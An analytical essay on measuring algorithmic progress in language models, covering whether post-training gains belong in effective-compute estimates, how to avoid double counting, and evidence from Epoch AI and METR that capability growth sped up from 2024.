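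Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured progress by METR's time horizon instead. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI system completes half the time. They subtracted the contribution of compute from the growth of the horizon:

ln(algorithmic progress) = ln(growth of horizon) / s − ln(growth of training compute).

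All three quantities are yearly factors, and s is the slope of ln(horizon) against ln(training compute) for models built with the same methods. They estimated s at about 0.45 from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, which is growth of 3.3× a year. If s is 0.45, that growth requires effective compute to increase 14× a year. Their result of 3.5× a year implies that the remaining factor of about 4 came from training compute. The result depends heavily on s. It would be almost 8× a year if s were 0.35, and less than 2× if s were 0.6.

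Ho and colleagues used the slope within the Llama families to subtract the effect of compute from the capability scores of frontier models. The remainder, which they call algorithmic quality, rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing that by the average Llama slope of 0.168 and exponentiating gives e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year. Using each family's own slope instead gives 4×, 5× and 20×.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses a more direct method. For each level of a combined benchmark score, Scher found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, then measured how fast this minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. Across levels, it fell by a median of 16× a year and a weighted average of about 60×.

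Trend lines fitted to so few models can be very inaccurate. In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and had used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. Scher's method also measures how fast developers catch up with an existing capability, which can be faster than progress at the frontier because they can learn from models that already have it.

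Anthropic has published a rate for post-training alone, 3× a year, but calls it an informal estimate and gives no reasoning for it.

| Estimate | Method | Yardstick | Yearly rate | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | statistical model of 231 language models | log-perplexity | 3× (95% interval 1.5× to 64×) | left out |
| Whitfill and colleagues | growth of the horizon minus the effect of compute | METR's time horizon | 3.5×, which Epoch AI rounds to 3× (95% interval 1.9× to 37×) | in the scores, little of it in the compute |
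| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Llama slope applied to frontier models | combined benchmark score | 6× (2× to 50× across families); alternative methods give 10× (2× to 400×) and 20× (7× to 40×) | in the scores, little of it in the compute |
| MIRI | lowest compute at each capability level | combined benchmark score | median 16×; overall guess for the next year 20× (80% interval 2× to 200×) | in the scores, little of it in the compute |
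| Anthropic | none published | none stated | 3×, no interval | post-training only |

The three middle rows use finished models' scores, which reflect everything the developer did to the models. The compute figures are outside estimates that mostly cover pretraining, because developers publish little about the rest.

Suppose two models were each pretrained with the same methods and 10²⁵ FLOP. The later one also had RL, which used another 10²⁵ FLOP and raised its benchmark scores as much as a tenfold larger pretraining run would have. An estimate of algorithmic progress based on perplexity would show none. An estimate based on benchmarks would be 10× if it counted only pretraining compute and 5× if it counted all training compute.

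A yearly rate also includes only the growth in the gain from post-training. If post-training multiplies every model's effective compute by 5 in both years, it doesn't affect the rate. If the factor rises from 5 to 15, the rate triples. A measured rate of 6× could therefore combine 2× from pretraining with 3× from improvements in post-training, but many other combinations are possible.

Dividing a published rate that includes post-training by one that excludes it doesn't isolate post-training's contribution, because the studies also differ greatly in their yardsticks, models and periods. Whitfill and colleagues include post-training and get 3.5×, hardly more than the 3× estimate that excludes it, while Scher includes it and gets 16×. By the conversion that Ho and colleagues fitted between capability and time horizon, frontier models improved at a rate equivalent to a horizon growing 7.6× a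 year. Using that rate instead of 3.3× in Whitfill and colleagues' formula would raise their result from 3.5× to about 22× without changing how they treat post-training.

Anson Ho's best guess in the 2026 essay is about 10× a year after counting all training compute, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. He didn't calculate this figure from the other estimates, and he suggests it could change from day to day. He also points out that 10× a year would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, and that the two designs don't look different enough to explain such a gain.

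### The argument for including post-training

The argument has three premises:

1. Effective compute is meant to track capability.
2. Post-training raises capability per unit of training compute.
3. The gain can be expressed in the same unit as gains from pretraining.

If all of these are true, an estimate of effective compute that leaves post-training out is wrong for its purpose.

Researchers define effective compute so that it tracks capability. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a page that collects the organisation's research on the subject, explicitly counts better training techniques as part of that progress, and RL on verifiable rewards is one such technique.

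The gains from post-training are uneven, but the gains from changes to pretraining can be too. This is a reason to name the benchmarks behind any estimated rate of progress, whatever kind of training it covers. Reasoning training was worth about ten times the pretraining compute on mathematics and science tests and nothing on some others, so no single factor describes its effect. For pretraining, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on different collections of text and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. Models trained on the Pile, a mixture that includes scientific papers, program code and legal opinions, did worse than models trained on web pages linked from Reddit, but a programming test might have reversed the result. Ho and colleagues' single capability score still works reasonably well despite the unevenness.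 It explained, on average, 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks for which they had more than 40 scores.

A stronger objection to the claim that post-training raises capability per unit of training compute is that part of the gain comes from longer answers, which users pay for. In the conversion of Ord's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a tenfold gain shrinks to between 1.2× and 2.4× when the two models' answers are equally long. An estimate that counts only training compute would credit the developer with the full tenfold gain.

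Pretraining figures, by contrast, make overtrained models look less efficient than they are. Patel and Han note that developers train frontier models on up to 100 times the compute-optimal amount of text, because smaller models are cheaper to run. The extra training compute saves inference compute, but any figure based only on training compute leaves out that saving. Reasoning models have made such trade-offs between training and inference compute much larger.

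Secrecy about post-training compute adds little error to estimates of the efficiency gain if RL used no more compute than pretraining. In that case, leaving out RL compute overstates the gain by at most a factor of two, which is small compared with the intervals in the table. The error would grow if RL came to use several times the compute of pretraining. Secrecy does prevent outsiders from estimating how quickly post-training methods are improving.

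Whether the gain can be measured in the same unit depends partly on the source of the training data. When a model learns from a stronger model's answers, its own training compute is only part of the compute used to produce it. Suppose a student model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP matches a plain model trained with 10²⁵, after learning from a teacher that also took 10²⁵. The gain is a factor of 10 if only the student's compute is counted, 0.9 if all of the teacher's compute is added, and 9.1 if the teacher's compute is divided among a hundred students, and no accounting rule settles which of these figures is right.

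Human work can't be converted into FLOP. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including the simulated tasks on which they run RL. A model that improves because experts wrote thousands of worked solutions is more compute-efficient, but the gain comes from human work that a FLOP count leaves out. Leaving post-training out of the estimates doesn't avoid this problem, because developers also use synthetic and expert-written text before post-training.

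A final objection is that the introduction of reasoning training was a single step, which isn't enough to establish a rate. A tenfold gain is 10× a year when spread over one year, 3.2× over two and 1.6× over five. But pretraining has also advanced in steps. In the 2024 study, Epoch AI researchers credited the Transformer with almost two years' worth of progress, and Chinchilla scaling, the 2022 correction to the balance between parameters and training text, with another 8 to 16 months' worth. Forecasters should avoid extrapolating from a short period that contains a large step, whether in pretraining or post-training.

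None of these objections is a reason to exclude post-training in particular, although the one about inference comes close. The argument for including post-training holds for tasks on which models without it improve with more compute, as long as the estimate counts post-training compute and also reports the change in inference compute. The argument fails for abilities that more pretraining could never supply, such as browsing the web, because those abilities have no compute-equivalent gain to include.

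### What a pretraining-only series is good for

Estimates that cover only pretraining can use a single measure, prediction loss, which doesn't saturate as benchmarks do. This allowed Epoch AI's 2024 study to cover models from 2012 to 2023. Researchers can also test such estimates by training small networks with and without a given change and comparing the losses. An equivalent test of RL for reasoning would need a base model that can already solve some problems.

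Gundlach and colleagues used this advantage to look for the sources of the progress Epoch AI had measured. Epoch AI's 2024 study implied that pretraining methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The innovations that Gundlach and colleagues tested on small networks gave a combined gain of less than 10×. Adding published estimates for innovations they hadn't tested still gave less than 100×.

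They explain most of the gap by changes whose benefit grows with scale. Extrapolated to the compute that developers used in 2023, their measurements give a total gain of about 3,360×:

| Source of the gain, 2012 to 2023 | Factor | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from the LSTM to the Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× | 12% |

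The total corresponds to 2.1× a year. Two changes account for 88% of it, and much of their contribution came from larger training runs. The switch to the Transformer was worth about 77× at 2017 compute levels and 352× at 2023 levels. A training run of only 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained perhaps 20× from all the innovations together. Part of the apparently steady yearly rate may therefore be due to growth in compute, and algorithmic progress could slow if that growth does. A study of finished models' benchmark scores could not have separated these effects.

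However, the estimate for 2023 extrapolates a long way, from LSTM experiments below 10¹⁷ FLOP to about 10²² FLOP. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the measured difference in scaling by 25% either way, the two large changes still supplied most of the gain, but the exact factors could shift a good deal. Their total is also lower than Epoch AI's by a factor of 6.5, and they think better data, tokenizers and untested innovations might explain the difference.

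The 2024 study's model assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given date, which Anson Ho, its lead author, now calls clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimated rate much too low or as much as nine times too high, and Ho considers the criticism potentially devastating. Loss is also a less universal measure than it appears, because it depends on the text used for the test. Patel and Han couldn't rank their models by loss on a single body of text because the models were trained on different ones.

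The largest drawback of a pretraining-only series is that it now omits so much. Gundlach and colleagues stop at 2023 and exclude RL, reasoning and instruction tuning. If SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI kept the same base model from GPT-4o to GPT-5, such a series would show no progress in the company's main models over 18 months. It remains the best evidence on how pretraining methods improve, but it is a poor measure of how capability per unit of compute has changed since 2024.

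### Better data and other kinds of progress

Some critics think that adding post-training to the total makes an already confused number worse. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, divides progress into five kinds:

- Improvements to the core learning method. Apart from the Transformer itself, Byrnes guesses that these have added less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year.
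- Methods that let models handle long texts. Byrnes considers them very important but can't put a number on them.
- Optimisations for particular chips and model sizes. These can save a lot, but they have a ceiling, since no chip can run at more than 100% of its capacity.
- Better data, including expert-written examples and distillation.
- Changes that he thinks aren't really measurable as efficiency, such as RLHF, RL on verifiable rewards, handling images, and tools.

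Byrnes, who acknowledges having no experience training language models, argues that similar published rates can measure quite different things. Epoch AI's halving time of 8 months refers to pretraining. Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed 4× a year, which gives a halving time of 6 months, but his figure includes more efficient use of hardware. *The Price of Progress* gives a rate of about 3× a year, or a halving time of 7½ months, but for the cost of running models. The similarity of these rates is therefore not evidence that any of them is right.

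He also suspects double counting in Amodei's figure. Suppose a company uses its chips at 60% of their capacity. It buys more, utilisation drops to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. They might call this a 1.5× efficiency improvement. But anyone who counts the additional chips at 60% utilisation has already included that improvement in compute, so adding it to algorithmic progress would count it twice. Byrnes is inferring that Anthropic calculates this way, since Amodei didn't explain the figure.

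Byrnes overstates his case when he claims that the gain from RL on verifiable rewards can't be measured as efficiency. Epoch AI estimated that gain in pretraining compute, with wide margins of error, on tests where ordinary models improve with scale. His claim is much stronger for tools and image input, which no amount of text pretraining can replace. Separating the gains into kinds, as he does, is still useful because the kinds have different limits. Hardware limits how far optimisations can go, and further gains from longer answers make every query more expensive.

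Better data may be the largest of the five kinds. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, points out that Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Llama 2 but performs vastly better. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages, whereas Qwen3 learned from huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions close to what benchmarks test. Millidge names RL on verifiable rewards and midtraining as the main real changes in method, but adds that both depend on their datasets. He bases these views on experience in the field, not detailed evidence, and proposes testing them by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute.

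Patel and Han ran a small version of that experiment a year later. They took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and compared benchmark scores. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text was equivalent to multiplying compute by 12.0, while replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one was equivalent to multiplying it by 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, the text accounted for about two-thirds of the gain.

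The two factors multiply to 44, but changing both at once gave a gain of only 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, too, the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains.

Better data may matter less at the frontier. Patel and Han suspect that small models need carefully chosen text because they can absorb little, while large models benefit from almost any text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to repeat it many times. They think better model designs mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit the study's small runs couldn't measure. They studied only the selection of existing web text, not synthetic or expert-written data. Measuring progress by benchmark scores also favors data improvements, since better text raises those scores more visibly than it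 lowers loss.

Nanochat, a small open project by Andrej Karpathy, gives some idea of how the different kinds of progress might combine. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73 of computing, while the original cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving might consist of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning methods, 2.5× from optimisations and 8× from better data. Excluding hardware, the saving is 100× in seven years, or 1.9× a year. He chose the components to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible.

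The importance of data also makes it harder to track pretraining progress separately from post-training. Some of the reasoning text used in midtraining comes from models that RL has already improved, so a base model's benchmark scores can rise because of an earlier model's post-training. Measuring loss on ordinary text avoids most of this effect.

### Three accounts of one model

An invented example shows how much the choice of account matters. Last year a developer pretrained model A on 10²⁵ FLOP, with negligible post-training. This year it pretrains model B on 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with methods that make each FLOP worth three of last year's, then uses another 10²⁵ FLOP for RL. Model A writes 1,000 tokens per answer and model B writes 10,000. At those lengths, the RL improves B's scores by the same amount as an eightfold increase in pretraining compute would. With B limited to 1,000 tokens, the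 RL is equivalent to only a twofold increase, so the longer answers supply the other factor of four.

| | Pretraining only | One figure for everything | Separate lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute | 2× | 3× | 2× for pretraining, then 1.5× for adding RL |
| Gain in capability, as compute | 6× | 48× | 6× from pretraining, 2× from RL at equal length, 4× from longer answers |
| Algorithmic progress | 3× | 16× | 3× for pretraining; 1.3× for RL at equal length |
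| Tokens per answer | not counted | not counted | 10× |

The 48× gain in effective compute is the product of 2× from more pretraining compute, 3× from better methods and 8× from RL. Total training compute tripled, so the efficiency gain is 16×. In the separate account, RL at equal length doubles effective compute but multiplies training compute by 1.5, so the efficiency gain is about 1.3×.

All of these figures are correct, but they measure different things. The pretraining figure measures how much better the developer has become at training models on text, so it is the right one for comparing progress over a decade or forecasting the next base model.

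The single figure is an estimate of how much training compute it takes to build a system with a given capability. A regulator who wants to know how soon smaller developers could match today's best model needs that figure to include post-training. If the gain is the same at smaller scales, reaching last year's capability now takes a sixteenth of the training compute. But the figure leaves out that each answer takes ten times as many tokens, which the regulator would also want to know.

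Separate lines show where the improvement came from and who pays for it. This matters for forecasting because the lines may not keep growing together. If pretraining methods improve by 3× again next year while RL and answer length don't change, someone who extrapolates the single figure will expect 16×, while someone who tracks the lines separately can expect 3×. However, separate lines require the most information, including the model's scores at several answer lengths and the compute used for RL. Developers have this for their own models, but outsiders rarely do.

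A single figure that counts all training compute is therefore the best choice available to outsiders estimating overall capability, as long as they also report the change in inference compute. They should report the pretraining-only rate too, as one component of the total.

### Combining rates without counting twice

The most common danger is counting post-training twice by multiplying a benchmark-based rate by a factor for post-training. For the invented model, an outsider who knew only the pretraining compute would measure a gain of 48/2, or 24×. Multiplying this by the 8× from RL would give 192×, but the 24× already includes the gain from RL. The 24× is too high only because it leaves out the compute that RL used.

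The same mistake is easy to make with published figures. Multiplying Ho and colleagues' 6× by Anthropic's 3× for post-training gives 18×, but the 6× already includes whatever post-training added to the scores of their frontier models. Epoch AI's 3×, which is based on perplexity, leaves post-training out, so multiplying it by Anthropic's 3× avoids the overlap. The product, 9×, is close to Anson Ho's guess of 10×, but it is weak support because Anthropic's figure has no published basis, the two rates are based on different measures, and gains from different techniques often don't multiply.

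Some published numbers are comparisons between models, not yearly rates. These include the tenfold gain from reasoning training and the 5× to 30× gains that Davidson and colleagues found for single techniques. Epoch AI's 2026 list of estimates puts them in the same column as the yearly rates, so a reader could confuse the two.

Before adding a factor for post-training to an estimated rate of algorithmic progress, a forecaster should check whether the benchmark scores used in the estimate came from post-trained models. If they did, the rate already includes the gains from post-training, and the only correction needed is to add the post-training compute that the estimate left out. This lowers the rate if post-training compute has grown faster than pretraining compute.

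## Whether leaving post-training out hides a speedup after 2022

The pretraining-only rate of about 3× a year comes from models released between 2012 and 2023. A forecaster who still uses it assumes that nothing important changed after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The argument that something did change has three steps:

1. After ChatGPT, developers competing for users moved effort from pretraining into post-training.
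2. Post-training improves what a model can do without lowering its loss on ordinary text, so a series based on pretraining loss misses the improvement.
3. Such a series can therefore look steady while capability per unit of training compute rises faster than before.

Capability started to rise faster, and OpenAI's pretraining losses didn't show it at the time. But the speedup appears in 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release, and the evidence that competition caused it is weak.

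### OpenAI's pretraining losses

OpenAI's published losses are the most direct test of the second step. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds that the losses of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, though the models came out almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. Over the same period, the company's best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 27 points, and the loss does not reflect most of that gain.

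The losses may be less flat than they look. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If the new one cuts the same code into fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict. With 10% fewer tokens, for example, a model as good as GPT-4 would have a loss per token of 0.91/0.9, or 1.01, unless OpenAI corrected for the change. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is some kind of measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts it but can't rule it out, and notes that OpenAI tested on a small amount of text.

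Pretraining methods may also have improved while the loss stayed flat. If a later OpenAI model reached GPT-4's loss with a fifth of the compute, OpenAI's methods had become five times as efficient, but the curve would still be flat. OpenAI published the losses without the training compute, so outsiders can't tell how much its methods improved.

The first step of the argument is harder to date. The clearest signs of a shift towards post-training come from 2024 and 2025. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, who lead the International AI Safety Report, a review of the field backed by 30 countries, wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that developers now train all major general-purpose models with reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning. They also found that the past year's gains had largely not needed larger training runs. In that time, the best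 scores rose from about 10% to 25% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, and from about 5% to 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from over 100 fields. For 2023, the first year after ChatGPT, no developer appears to have published how much staff time, data or compute it moved into post-training.

### The bend in 2024

Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in the ECI using the 17 models that set a new record from December 2021 to December 2025. It fitted one straight line to their scores, then two lines that meet at a break, trying 5,000 dates for the break. The best fit put the break on 8 April 2024. The record score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year afterwards, 1.85 times as fast.

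Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared them using AIC and BIC, two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. Two lines scored better on both. By the BIC, the stricter criterion, the data are about six times as probable if the pace changed as if it didn't. Epoch AI then randomly resampled the 17 records 2,000 times, and two lines scored better about 80% of the time on the BIC and 90% on the AIC. A change of pace is therefore likely, but its size is uncertain, with a 90% interval for the speedup of 1.3 to 3.1.

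Growth in METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, also sped up. Epoch AI finds that this growth became 40% faster in October 2024, which would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five.

A later analysis by Epoch AI, with data up to 1 September 2026, fits separate trend lines to reasoning models and to all other models. The highest score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since the first ones appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year among other models between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.

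These averages smooth over a very uneven record. Some of the 17 models in the first analysis show how uneven:

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 |

In the 13 months after GPT-4, when the race should have been speeding up progress, the record rose by only 1.5 points. The average of 8.3 points a year before the break depends heavily on large gains in early 2022, and Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain. GPT-4's own score is also uncertain, with a 90% interval of 115 to 133 in this version of the index, so the lull may be partly measurement error. Epoch AI reports that leaving out models from before 2023 doesn't substantially change its conclusions.

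#### Capability per unit of compute

A faster rise in capability doesn't by itself show a faster rise in efficiency, because developers may have used more training compute. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute allow a rough check of the argument's third step, which is about efficiency. The estimates are 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, 2.7 × 10²⁵ for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. The table uses ECI scores from the September 2026 version of the index and the conversion from earlier, in which a tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds 9.2 points.

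| | GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Period | March 2023 to June 2024 | June 2024 to August 2025 |
| Rise on the ECI | 3.8 points | 20 points |
| The same rise as pretraining compute | 2.6× | 149× |
| Growth in training compute | 1.3× | 2.4× |
| Gain in efficiency | 2.0× | 61× |
| Gain per year | 1.7× | 38× |

The second rate is far too high to project forward, since it covers little more than a year and includes the arrival of reasoning models. It also counts gains from GPT-5's longer answers as gains from training. But it remains higher than the first rate under fairly pessimistic assumptions. If GPT-4's true score were at the bottom of its interval, the first rate would rise to 5× a year. If training GPT-5 had taken 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the top of Epoch AI's range, the second rate would fall to 14×.

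So the third step holds from about mid-2024. For the first year and a half after ChatGPT's release, the same calculation gives a rate below the usual 3×.

### Eight curves and four measures

A speedup can take forms other than two straight lines that meet. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves: a single straight line, a line with at most one break, a pair of separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five curves that accelerate smoothly. Those five range from one that speeds up very slowly to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

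The researchers fitted each curve to four measures of capability:

- the ECI;
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon;
- an index that they built from several mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME;
- an index that they built from WeirdML V2, the test of unusual machine-learning tasks.

The researchers judged each curve by how well it predicted models it had not been fitted to. For the ECI, they began with models released up to June 2024, fitted each curve and measured its errors on later models. Then they added one more model and repeated the process. The main criterion was the error over the next six months. A flexible curve does not score better on this test by following noise in old data, as it might if the researchers had judged only how closely it fitted.

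Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of a speedup. Across those three, the separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models had a one-time jump and a trend two to three times as steep. The conclusions held for four ways of preparing the data, including one that used only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

For each measure, however, some of the smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well. The study is therefore good evidence that progress got faster, but it doesn't show whether progress moved to a new steady pace or is still accelerating. The pair of lines may also have an advantage, since forecasting with it requires knowing which kind of model is coming next.

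The study also cannot show which part of reasoning training mattered, because the label "reasoning model" covers three changes that developers made within a few months. They began to use more reinforcement learning, trained models to write long chains of thought, and let them use more inference compute.

WeirdML V2 was the exception, since a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and because developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at that kind of work. If so, WeirdML is close to a control group and suggests how fast models improve where the new training doesn't apply. But it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a modest change of pace could have gone unnoticed.

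The three measures that show a speedup focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI cautions that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

The essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* takes this doubt further, arguing that any benchmark with mechanical scoring selects for tidy tasks, while real work is messier. Its main evidence is OpenAI's data on internal research tasks. The length of task that the models could handle at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. This is a fair reason for caution about the level and recent growth of the benchmarks, but the comparison covers only a few months of one year, so it can't show whether progress on real work sped up in 2024.

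### Why the break comes before o1

The estimated break, in April 2024, is about 16 months after the release of ChatGPT and five months before that of OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, so neither release matches it closely. The 90% interval for the date runs from 17 March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT, to 19 August 2024, a few weeks before o1-preview.

RLHF is a poor explanation for the April 2024 break. Epoch AI's table dates InstructGPT, which was trained with RLHF, to 27 January 2022, more than two years earlier. If RLHF had permanently changed the pace, the effect should have appeared much sooner. RLHF could have produced a one-time gain in 2022, but the break is a lasting change in slope.

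Reasoning models fit better than the dates suggest, because of how Epoch AI found the break. Its two lines have to meet, so they can't represent a sudden jump. If the record jumps when reasoning models arrive and then climbs more steeply, the second line has to start rising earlier to reach the higher level. Epoch AI's later analysis makes it possible to see how much earlier. On 12 September 2024, the line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 and the line for ordinary models at 132.6, a gap of 4.7 points. The first rises about 7.8 points a year faster. Extended backwards, the two lines meet

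4.7 / 7.8 ≈ 0.6 years

before that date, in early February 2024. A method that forces the lines to meet could therefore place the break in early 2024 even if nothing at all had changed before September.

One data point may also have made the estimated break date too early. The table behind the April estimate lists Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro once, dated May 2024, with a score of 132.3. The 2026 table separates the May version (127.2) from the version released in September (132.7). The older table seems to have listed the September version's score under the May date. Correcting it would remove a large jump just after the supposed break and probably move the break later.

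But progress among ordinary models also sped up, and reasoning models can't explain that. In the 2026 table, the record among ordinary models rose by 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo, then by 10 points in less than 11 months from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4.5, or about 11 points a year. The 6 points a year that Epoch AI reports is an average of a very slow year and a fast one.

GPT-4.5's size explains some of this, but without it, the rate through Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025 is still about 10 points a year. GPT-4 may also have been so far ahead for its time that other developers spent a year catching up before the record rose again. In that case, methods need not have changed in the spring of 2024, and the slow year and the fast one are part of the same trend.

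A third possibility is that developers were already using reinforcement learning on checkable problems in models that didn't write long chains of thought. METR's results are compatible with this. Epoch AI classes the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a non-reasoning model, yet it had a time horizon of 30 minutes, compared with 22 minutes for o1-preview and 9 for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. METR's tasks are mostly programming, where such training would help most. However, the margins of error are wide, and better code in the pretraining data could have had the same effect. Anthropic hasn't published enough about the model's training to tell which explanation is right.

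Some other method that companies never disclosed could also have contributed for a while, but it is a weak explanation for the whole change. The faster trend has lasted for two years, so a single method behind it would have to keep producing gains, and several companies would have to have found it and kept it secret. The history of reasoning models suggests that important methods don't stay exclusive for long. DeepSeek-R1 and a reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash came out within about four months of o1-preview, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet within six.

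The simplest explanation is that reasoning models caused most of the speedup, and that a smaller change, or a recovery from the lull after GPT-4, began a few months earlier. But there are 17 records, and the scores are uncertain by several points, so the data can't distinguish these possibilities with any confidence.

### A step or a lasting change

A new method can raise capability once or make it rise faster from then on, and for a while the two look the same.

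Suppose algorithms improve by 3× a year, and a new kind of post-training adds a one-time tenfold gain that spreads through the industry over two years. The extra gain is √10, or 3.16×, in each of those years, so the measured rate is 3 × 3.16, or about 9.5× a year. After that it returns to 3×. The table compares the total efficiency gain since the start in this case with the total under a lasting change to 9.5× a year.

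| After | No new method | Tenfold step over two years | Lasting change to 9.5× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3× | 9.5× | 9.5× |
| 2 years | 9× | 90× | 90× |
| 3 years | 27× | 270× | about 850× |
| 4 years | 81× | 810× | 8,100× |

Progress over the first two years averages 9.5× a year in both cases. If the gain was a step, a forecast for year four based on that rate is ten times too high. The step still leaves the developers permanently about two years ahead of where they would have been at 3× a year, but that lead doesn't grow.

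A little over two years have passed since the first reasoning models, which is long enough for a first comparison using the ECI. A single tenfold step in compute adds 9.2 points, or 4.6 a year if it takes two years. Added to the old trend of about 6 points a year, that gives between 10 and 11, but the record has risen by 14 a year. The rise hasn't slowed. It was 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

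The gap between the two trends supports the same conclusion. In September 2024 it was 4.7 points, equivalent to about 3× the pretraining compute. If ordinary models had stayed on their trend after GPT-4.5, the gap would have reached 18 points by June 2026, or nearly 100×, which is more than a single tenfold gain can produce.

The calculation depends on a trend line for ordinary models that nobody can check after February 2025, when developers stopped setting records with such models. If ordinary models had instead kept improving by 11 points a year, as they did between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.5, they would have reached about 152 by June 2026. The gap would then be only 10 points, or 12×, and a single step would explain nearly all of it. However, the faster pace of ordinary models from the spring of 2024 would still need an explanation.

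#### Reinforcement learning from a low base

The speedup could also last several years and still be temporary. If it came from scaling up reinforcement learning many times from a small base, progress should slow once reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the whole training budget.

By Ord's exchange rate, the drop would be easy to see. The yearly gain from scaling reinforcement learning would fall from the equivalent of a 10× increase in pretraining compute to 1.6×, or from 9.2 points on the ECI to less than 2. If nothing else changed, the record ECI score would rise about 7 points a year instead of 14.

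Epoch AI's forecast put that change in 2026, and the index shows no sign of it so far. The trend line gives about 168 for mid-November 2026, with a 90% interval of roughly 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174, reported that month, is at the top of the range. A single score this high is hard to reconcile with a slowdown, though it isn't evidence of a second speedup.

This doesn't refute the explanation, because pretraining changed at the same time. OpenAI's loss began to fall about seven times faster in February 2026, which OpenAI attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. Better base models may have made up for slower gains from reinforcement learning and kept the total on a straight line by coincidence. Checking this would require OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures for reinforcement learning compute in 2025 and 2026, which neither company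 appears to have published.

The pretraining record therefore does not show a speedup that occurred in 2024, but it does show one in 2026 that was not yet clear in the public index by that summer, so neither measure can replace the other.

Some of the recent speedup may not be visible in released models. In November 2026, METR assessed how much AI systems were speeding up research at Anthropic. According to the newsletter essay *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. The unreleased models make it much harder to argue that there was a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos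 model and otherwise no change of pace, as someone who looked only at released models could conclude.

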